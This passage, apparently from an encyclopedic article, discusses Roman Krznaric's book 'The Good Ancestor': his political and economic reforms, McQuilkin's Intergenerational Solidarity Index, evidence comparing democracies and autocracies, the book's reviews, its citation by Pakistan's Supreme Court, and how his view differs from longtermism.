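The last reform would move power away from central governments, which Krznaric thinks corporations capture too easily. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, 279 American mayors representing a fifth of the country's population pledged to uphold it. Krznaric imagines Europe as a confederation of city-states.

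A national government can now usually overrule its cities. It is unclear who could overrule a member city in a confederation, which matters when one city's smoke drifts over another. Mayors also face elections every few years, so devolution does not remove the incentive that Krznaric blames for national short-termism. He argues that countries with decentralised politics, such as Switzerland and Japan, do better on the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, but both still have national governments, so their scores are weak evidence about how independent cities would do.

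### The economy and culture

The economic programme starts from *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study by Donella and Dennis Meadows and others. They concluded that if population, industry and resource use kept growing as they were, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years and human welfare would then decline. Krznaric adds Herman Daly's argument that the economy's use of materials cannot grow forever because the economy is part of a biosphere that does not grow. This limit applies to materials rather than money, so a believer in green growth can accept it and still expect incomes to rise if people find ways to produce more value from less material.

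Krznaric adopts Raworth's doughnut economics as a positive goal. Her model has two rings. The inner ring marks a social foundation, below which people lack essentials such as food, healthcare and education. The outer ring marks an ecological ceiling, beyond which humanity damages the systems that support life. A good economy keeps everyone between the rings. Amsterdam adopted the model in 2020 to guide its recovery from the pandemic. The model makes it harder to hide ecological damage or poverty behind a rising national income, but it does not settle how countries should share the resource use and pollution still possible within the ecological limits.

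In his *Observer* review (2020), Andrew Anthony gives figures that show the scale of the change needed. Krznaric puts Earth Overshoot Day, when humanity has used as much as nature can regenerate in a year, at 29 July. In 2020 the pandemic moved it to 20 August. Demand therefore fell from about 1.74 Earths' worth of resources to 1.57, so even an extraordinary economic shutdown cut it by only about a tenth. Producing less of everything would be a painful way to close the gap, which supports Krznaric's emphasis on changing how people produce things.

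He proposes five measures:

- a tax on share trades that falls the longer the investor has held the shares
- a circular economy, in which one activity's waste becomes another's raw material
- more local production
- democratic control of renewable energy, so that a rich minority cannot monopolise it
- rewilding, which lets damaged ecosystems recover until they can sustain themselves

Jones adds that the book also supports ending quarterly company reports and separating chief executives' bonuses from short-term results.

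The share tax is the most precise of these ideas. In *Living for the long term*, Russell-Walling (2021) attributes it to Jeremy Lent, a former technology executive. The rate would be 10% on shares held for less than a day and would fall gradually to 1% on shares held for up to 20 years, with no tax after that. If the tax applies to the full value of each sale, a trader who sold everything daily would lose about 65% of her capital in ten days, while a fund that sold after 19 years would pay the equivalent of about 0.05% a year. The tax would almost certainly end day trading in the shares it covered. It would do less to make companies plan for the long term, because an investor could hold shares in an oil company for more than 20 years and pay no tax. Traders might also move to other countries or switch to contracts that track share prices.

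Krznaric's cultural proposals rely on art and stories to make future people feel real. One example of cathedral thinking is *Future Library*, for which the artist Katie Paterson planted a thousand trees near Oslo in 2014. She asks one writer a year for a manuscript that nobody will read until 2114, when the trees will supply the paper.

### The Intergenerational Solidarity Index

Krznaric uses McQuilkin's Intergenerational Solidarity Index to find out which political systems already serve future people. According to *About the Index*, McQuilkin began it as a thesis at the University of Iceland in 2015 and later revised it for *The Good Ancestor*. He defines intergenerational solidarity as investments or sacrifices intended to benefit future generations.

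The 2018 version covered 120 countries with 92% of the world's population. It had nine indicators, three each for the environment, the economy and society. McQuilkin scored each out of 100, multiplied the nine scores together and took the ninth root. A single bad result lowers this geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. A country with eight scores of 100 and one of 1 would get 60 instead of 89. Norway came first with 78 and Mongolia last with 10.

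The version in the book covers 122 countries and adds a tenth indicator, a penalty for producing fossil fuels.

| Dimension | Indicator | Scores 1 at | Scores 100 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Change in forest cover | Loss of 0.25% a year or more | No loss |
| Environment | National income per hectare of carbon footprint | $0 | $25,000 |
| Environment | Renewable and nuclear share of energy | 0% | 100% |
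| Economy | Wealth inequality (Gini coefficient, out of 100) | 90 | 60 |
| Economy | Current account balance | Deficit of 10% of GDP | Balance or surplus |
| Economy | Savings, adjusted for depletion and pollution | 0% of national income | 20% |
| Society | Pupils per primary teacher | 50 | 10 |
| Society | Child mortality compared with that expected for the country's income | 50% higher | 50% lower |
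| Society | Births per woman, adjusted for child mortality | 1.05 or 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Penalty | Fossil fuel production per person | 1,000 gigajoules | None |

McQuilkin now takes an ordinary average within each dimension, which softens the effect of one bad indicator, and a geometric mean across the three dimensions. He then applies the penalty:

Score = (environment × economy × society)^(1/3) × (penalty score / 100)^0.1

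Suppose a country averages 60 on the environment, 50 on the economy and 80 on society. The geometric mean is about 62, and the country keeps that score if it produces no fossil fuels. A penalty score of 50 lowers the result to 58, and the lowest penalty score, 1, lowers it to 39. The last drop is 37%, although the index's own description gives 33%.

### The case against a benign dictator

Some prominent scientists have suggested that democracy cannot cope with long-term dangers. James Lovelock said in 2010 that it might be necessary to put democracy "on hold for a while", and Martin Rees wrote that only an "enlightened despot" could push through the measures the century needs. Krznaric replies in *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less* (openDemocracy) that admirers of autocracy point to China and Singapore but ignore Saudi Arabia, Russia and Cambodia.

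He and McQuilkin compared the index with a standard measure of liberal democracy from the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, and split the countries into 60 democracies and 62 autocracies. Of the 25 highest scorers on the index, 21 were democracies. If political system made no difference, there would be about 12. Autocracies made up 21 of the 25 lowest scorers. The average score was 60 for democracies and 42 for autocracies.

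This is a good reply to anyone who thinks autocracy in general produces foresight, but a weaker one to admirers of China. Krznaric says that China, in 25th place, "doesn't even make it into the top tier", but his main result comes from the top 25 countries, which include China. It ranks above 39 of the 60 democracies, including Norway, Germany, Britain and the United States. His better point is that nobody who abolishes elections can choose to get China's government rather than Cambodia's. He adds that benign dictatorships do not stay benign for long.

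The rankings also depend heavily on how McQuilkin built the index. Norway fell from first place in the 2018 version to 26th, which Krznaric attributes mainly to its fossil fuel production. McQuilkin has a reasonable case for penalizing this production, because oil money can pay for schools and savings that seem generous toward future people while the oil itself harms them. But some of the largest producers, such as Saudi Arabia, are autocracies, so the penalty probably widens the gap Krznaric reports. According to the Intergenerational Solidarity Index's *Data* page, McQuilkin has made the figures public, so anyone can recalculate the averages without the penalty.

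National income is a more serious difficulty. Rich countries are more often democracies and can more easily afford teachers and clean energy. In 2018 McQuilkin found that income per person accounted for 22% of the variation in scores. The revised index may be more sensitive to income, because it replaces carbon footprint per person with the income a country earns per unit of footprint. Poor countries did well on the old measure. The Intergenerational Solidarity Index's *Correlations* page acknowledges that wealth may influence both political stability and solidarity.

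McQuilkin and Krznaric have partial answers to the objection that wealth may explain the link between democracy and high scores. The index already adjusts child mortality for income, and Nepal, Costa Rica and Uruguay all rank highly without being among the richest countries. McQuilkin also points out that foresight may make countries rich. But a few high-scoring countries are not enough to separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth, which would require comparing democracies and autocracies with similar incomes.

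Several indicators are also open to dispute. McQuilkin chose 1.8 births per woman because it would shrink the population slowly without leaving too few young people to support the old. He admits that this is unfair to countries where birth rates have only begun to fall. A country can also score well without intending to help anyone. Poverty keeps carbon footprints low, and mountains and rivers make clean electricity easy to produce in Norway. Bad luck also affects scores, since storms have destroyed forests in Sweden and beetles have destroyed them in Canada. McQuilkin acknowledges these problems and calls the index a working yardstick. It is most useful for asking why a country does badly, and less reliable for judging whether its leaders care about the future.

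### A later test

In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (2025), Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple cite Krznaric and McQuilkin's comparison and examine the question with data for more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. They combine six expert ratings into a measure of "long-term benevolence". Three ratings concern how leaders justify and debate their decisions, and the other three cover spending on public goods and equal access to schooling and healthcare.

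Democracies scored higher on average in every decade. The pattern remained when the economists left out 23 high-income countries, so wealth is less likely to explain the whole gap. Adjusting for background differences such as geography, religion and legal history reduced the gap in the 2010s by about a quarter, but left a large difference of almost one standard deviation.

Their most useful finding is that hardly any autocracies stand out for long-term benevolence. Singapore was the only one among the 20 highest scorers in the 2010s, and a larger share of democracies than autocracies exceeded any given score. Economic growth varies much more among autocracies than among democracies, and admirers of autocracy sometimes credit unusually wise rulers for fast growth in some of them. If that were right, more autocracies should also stand out for long-term benevolence. Millemaci and colleagues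 suggest that rulers' self-interest is a likelier explanation for the fast growth.

The ratings for respectful debate come close to measuring democracy itself. Most of the results held without the three ratings of decision-making, but the measure no longer helped to predict public investment. The economists are also cautious about causation, because societies with the conditions for good government may be more likely to become democracies. The six ratings include no environmental measure, so the study cannot show that democracies are better at preventing ecological collapse.

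Both comparisons concern ordinary democracies, which hold the elections that Krznaric blames for short-termism. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Intergenerational Solidarity Index* (2022) concludes that short-termism is not inherent in democracy, which is hard to reconcile with Krznaric's claim that it is part of representative democracy's DNA. He can reply that even the best performers should do better. But evidence that elected governments outperform dictatorships does not show that guardians, assemblies or city-states would be an improvement on elected governments. To test that, researchers would have to compare democracies that adopt these reforms with similar ones that do not.

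## Reviews, translations and influence on public debate

Almost all reviewers accepted Krznaric's diagnosis that short-termism does serious harm, but they disagreed about his reforms. Some found them hopeful, and others thought them too distant or too vague.

### Endorsements

Much of the praise for the book comes from endorsements rather than reviews. Krznaric's website has 37 favourable extracts from journalists, academics and public figures under the heading "Selected reviews". The Edge, U2's guitarist, says "our children's children will thank us for reading" it, and the musician Brian Eno recommends it to anyone looking for good news.

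Several endorsers had a connection to the book or its author. Krznaric presents Sophie Howe's post as Welsh commissioner as a model and praises Katie Paterson's *Future Library*. Stewart Brand co-founded the Long Now Foundation, where Krznaric is a research fellow. Their praise may be sincere, but it's weak evidence that the book can persuade a sceptic. Martin Rees recommends the book to policymakers and anyone who cares about their grandchildren's prospects. His support counts for more because Krznaric criticises his remark about an "enlightened despot".

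The most quotable line is "A philosopher's contribution to saving the world". Krznaric's website credits it to Andrew Anthony of the *Observer*, while The Experiment credits the *Guardian*, then the *Observer*'s sister paper. It reads like a newspaper subheading, which an editor would normally write, and it describes the book's ambition without judging the result. Anthony himself thought Krznaric was sound on the problem but covered familiar ground, and he found the solutions too remote to judge. That last complaint is fair about a Europe of city-states but less fair about the Welsh commissioner, whose record anyone can examine.

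### What the reviewers thought

Some of the warmest reviews came from professions that already plan decades ahead. The book gives them a vocabulary for defending work whose benefits take years to appear. Michael Pawlyn wrote in the *RIBA Journal* that it was essential for architects. Tim Beatley, in the *Journal of the American Planning Association*, thought its concepts could renew the case for public planning, and Helen Young, in the *London Review of Education*, saw lessons for teachers of every subject.

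Samantha Culp of *The Atlantic* noted that popular writing about the future usually promises to benefit its readers, whereas Krznaric asks them to act for distant descendants. Duncan Green, who reviewed the book for an Oxfam blog in July 2020, was equally warm and acknowledged that Krznaric's 2008 paper *How Change Happens* had shaped his thinking. Green later used the paper's title for a book of his own. The reviewer on Resilience (2021) praised Krznaric for inspiring action but doubted that anyone would agree with everything he says.

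Jones found the book "surprisingly uplifting" and its arguments convincing, but worried that it would mainly reach people who already think long term. He advised buying a second copy for someone less inclined to think that way. The pattern of praise for the book supports his worry. This limit would matter most for reforms such as the share tax, which would need support from people who profit from the present system. The book can still be useful to readers who already agree with it if some of them hold power.

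Grace Clover, in a review for a journal of intergenerational justice, called the book "conceptually sound" and admired how Krznaric makes political theory accessible. She also found it repetitive. Krznaric asks three times whether authoritarian governments plan better, when discussing Japan's past, modern China and the Intergenerational Solidarity Index. She thought the chapter on culture lost some of the momentum of the previous two because he mentioned some cultural projects only in passing.

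Clover reviewed the book alongside Richard Fisher's *The Long View* (2023) and noted that Fisher uses many of the same examples. She credited Krznaric with helping such books reach general readers. Krznaric also drew on Fisher's work, borrowing his estimate of future births. Clover agreed with most of Krznaric's argument but thought it would be much harder to measure whether he had changed how societies think.

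### Campbell's objections

The most critical review came from Blake Campbell, a seminary student writing in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*. He found Krznaric convincing about short-termism but thought his moral judgements selective and his solutions impractical.

Campbell asks why a book about people who cannot speak for themselves never mentions abortion. Krznaric's four moral arguments do not settle the matter because they concern what the living owe to people who will exist later, whereas the dispute over abortion is largely about the moral status of a fetus that exists now. Krznaric also does not claim that we have a duty to bring more people into existence, which would have made Campbell's question harder to avoid.

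Another complaint is that Krznaric assumes people do not care about the future, when most parents want their children to have better lives than they did. Krznaric can accept this about parents, since his concern is that their care rarely extends to strangers two centuries away, and that elections and markets produce harm nobody intends. Campbell also objects to the idea that humanity shares one goal, since many people would rather choose their own. This objection is stronger against one-planet thriving as a source of meaning in life than as a limit on pollution, because one person's emissions affect everyone else's choices.

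Campbell says Krznaric denounces nuclear energy while warning repeatedly about global warming. The book's appendix adds to this tension, because the Intergenerational Solidarity Index credits countries for nuclear power as well as renewables. Krznaric could argue that nuclear waste burdens later generations too heavily, but he would then need to compare that burden with the damage from the fossil fuels that reactors might replace.

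Campbell also doubts a claim late in the book that changing a pronoun could change the world, and says Krznaric offers no evidence for it. Campbell is less persuasive when he dismisses the whole programme because it would need all of humanity to cooperate. Wales created its commissioner without waiting for other countries, and a town can run a Future Design meeting by itself. Campbell still thought the book worth reading.

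### Translations and prizes

Krznaric's website lists editions of *The Good Ancestor* in Dutch, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese, Russian, Norwegian, Slovenian, Portuguese, Italian and German, with Korean and Arabic to follow. Penguin's *Roman Krznaric* gives a total of more than 25 languages for all his internationally bestselling books.

The American edition received an honorable mention in the 2020 Foreword INDIES, awards for books from independent publishers. Translations brought the book new attention in 2024, four years after it first appeared, when the Italian edition won the Demetra Prize for environmental writing and the German edition was a finalist for Knowledge Book of the Year.

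### The cement plant in the Salt Range

Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah of the Supreme Court of Pakistan cited *The Good Ancestor* and Krznaric's TED talk in *D. G. Khan Cement Company Ltd. Versus Government of Punjab*. In that ruling, on 15 April 2021, the court rejected the company's challenge to a ban on enlarging its plant.

The plant stands in the Salt Range, a region of Punjab that is short of water. In March 2018 the provincial government declared part of the range a "Negative Area", where nobody could build a cement plant or expand an existing one. The company argued that only local government had power over land use there, and that the province had acted hastily, without studying the groundwater in detail or hearing the company. It also claimed that the ban violated its freedom of trade and discriminated against it.

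Shah began with the province's legal authority. A 1963 ordinance requires its permission for any new or enlarged industrial plant, and he interpreted the ordinance's aim of organised and planned growth as sustainable development today. The problem crossed district boundaries, so the province could act. The constitution also allows the law to limit freedom of trade.

The province had hired two consultancies, NESPAK and Sogreah, to study the region's water, minerals, roads, farming and forests. They reported that the water table had fallen by an average of 64 feet at various locations and that shallow wells had dried up. On their advice, the province banned expansion on 979 square kilometres, or 11% of the area they had studied. The company commissioned its own report on groundwater, but Shah said it was not the court's job "to referee battles among experts", and asked only whether the government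 had acted rationally. He found no evidence for the company's claim that its new plant would need no water. On the question of a hearing, three company officials had attended a consultation meeting.

Shah takes up wider principles, including precaution, legal rights for nature and climate change, only after this. He cites Krznaric in paragraph 19, the last before the court's conclusion. Footnote 41 cites the book for the question of how future generations will look back on us and what legacy we will leave them. Footnote 44 cites the talk for a passage based on Janine Benyus's idea that species last by caring for the place that will care for their offspring. Shah borrows more than the footnotes show. He repeats the talk's line that the "great silent majority of future generations is rendered powerless", and says courts must "decolonize our future generations from the wrath of climate change".

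That last phrase changes Krznaric's metaphor. In *The Good Ancestor* the colonisers are living people, especially those in rich countries. Shah makes climate change the coloniser, keeping the sense of injustice without accusing anyone in particular.

Eline Mensink, a law student who discussed the case for Völkerrechtsblog, concluded that the book had a "clear impact" on the judge. The borrowed language shows she is right. She also noticed that the court raised the interests of future generations on its own initiative, as the company's case did not depend on them. But her claim that intergenerational justice played a key role in the decision is doubtful. The province had the legal power to impose the ban and a reasonable study to support it, so the company would almost certainly have lost even without Krznaric's influence on Shah.

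Some accounts of Krznaric's career go further than Mensink and call the book the basis for legal rulings. That is an exaggeration for this ruling, in which Krznaric gave Shah memorable words for a cause that courts had already taken up. Shah had reached similar views before the book existed. As a judge in Lahore, he had decided the Leghari climate case, which he cites here as a step towards climate justice. Nepal's Supreme Court, in a case Mensink describes, ordered the country's government in 2018 to pass a climate law that would protect both present and future generations.

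Those words may matter more in later cases. Article 189 of Pakistan's constitution binds other courts to any principle of law that the Supreme Court sets out, and lawyers could cite Shah's statement that its decisions "also adjudicate upon the rights of the future generations". The immediate effect was modest. The company could keep its existing plant if it met the required standards, and could seek permission to build in the neighbouring area. Shah added that the government could lift the ban if the valley's water recovered.

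### Krznaric's later public role

Shah's use of the talk suggests that Krznaric's speaking has spread the argument at least as effectively as the book. According to The Experiment, he gave the talk at TED's Countdown event, and his examples included a campaign to give nature legal personhood and a lawsuit by young activists. The American radio programme TED Radio Hour broadcast a segment with him, *Future generations can't speak up for themselves*, in June 2023. The Dutch public broadcaster VPRO made a documentary about the book's ideas, *Time Rebels*, and put it on YouTube in July 2021.

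In September 2022 Krznaric spoke to Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss, the kind of body he wants to give more power. His slides included Fisher's calculation and a statement by Oren Lyons, an Onondaga chief, that his council considers the welfare of the seventh generation in every decision.

According to the podcast EU Scream (2024), Krznaric's thinking had become part of a push for governments to plan much further ahead. The programme expected Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to create a portfolio for intergenerational fairness, and the UN secretary-general to appoint an envoy for future generations. Von der Leyen created the portfolio and gave it to Glenn Micallef. But many people had campaigned for such posts, and the programme offers no evidence that Krznaric's book was decisive.

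In *History for tomorrow*, Krznaric (2024) searches the last thousand years for help with present problems, such as what eighteenth-century Japan can teach about a regenerative economy. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a clearer place in this book than in *The Good Ancestor*. Krznaric looks for ideas about governing AI in the origins of capitalism, another human invention that its makers struggled to control.

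Krznaric has also become more impatient. He told EU Scream that it was too late to leave today's problems to "simmer on the low flame of gradualism", and that disruptive movements such as Extinction Rebellion were needed to speed up change. This urgency fits the lesson of the London sewers better than it fits citizens' assemblies, which need time to deliberate.

### How Krznaric differs from longtermism

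EU Scream also asked how concern for future generations could stay separate from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves helped develop this view within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The question had become urgent for campaigners because Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of the movement's main funders, was in prison for fraud.

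When Krznaric's book appeared, its admirers used the word more loosely. Jones hoped the book would nurture "long-termism", and the philosopher Rupert Read wrote in his endorsement, "We desperately need to become long-termist". After MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, Read co-wrote a fierce reply, *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*. He and his co-author complain that a "reckless ideology" has taken over the name. Like Krznaric, they prefer the term long-term thinking, by which they mean a responsibility to future people that does not require maximising value.

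Read and his co-author illustrate the difference with a world of 100 people, each with a happiness level of 100, for a total of 10,000. Doubling everyone's happiness would raise the total to 20,000. Adding 20,000 people with a level of 1 instead would raise it to 30,000. Someone who wants only the largest total must choose the second option, although the new lives are barely worth living. They say that MacAskill's reasoning leads to this choice, and that most people would reject it.

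Krznaric is closer to MacAskill on this point than Read's essay might suggest. The Scale, his comparison of future people with the living, also relies on numbers, and he doesn't explain why numbers should be given that much weight but no more.

Population is the clearest test. McQuilkin's index gives full marks to a birth rate that would slowly shrink the population. If the whole world kept to that rate, most of the future people in the Scale would never be born. A good ancestor in Krznaric's sense could accept this on a healthy planet, but anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would have to see it as an enormous loss. Krznaric also thinks economic growth has to end, whereas MacAskill, according to Read's essay, sees that as a danger and worries that there may be too few people in future.

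Greaves and MacAskill also look further ahead than Krznaric, considering thousands or even billions of years. Clover, drawing on an article by Marina Moreno, remarks that Krznaric might count as "presentist" beside them. This is a little unfair, because his hundred years are a minimum, and he spoke approvingly to Mason of time rebels who look a thousand or ten thousand years ahead. But the label fits practical models such as the Welsh commissioner and Future Design, which look only a few decades ahead.

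Read and his co-author end with a choice between two worlds. In the first, 20 billion people live at once, consume everything and die out. In the second, a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years, 10 billion in total. They prefer the second and say longtermists would have to prefer the first, other things being equal. Krznaric would surely choose the second too, since its people live within the Earth's limits. But the example exaggerates the practical disagreement, because a civilisation that lasts will usually contain more people than one that destroys itself. MacAskill and Krznaric both want humanity to survive but disagree about whether it should then keep growing.
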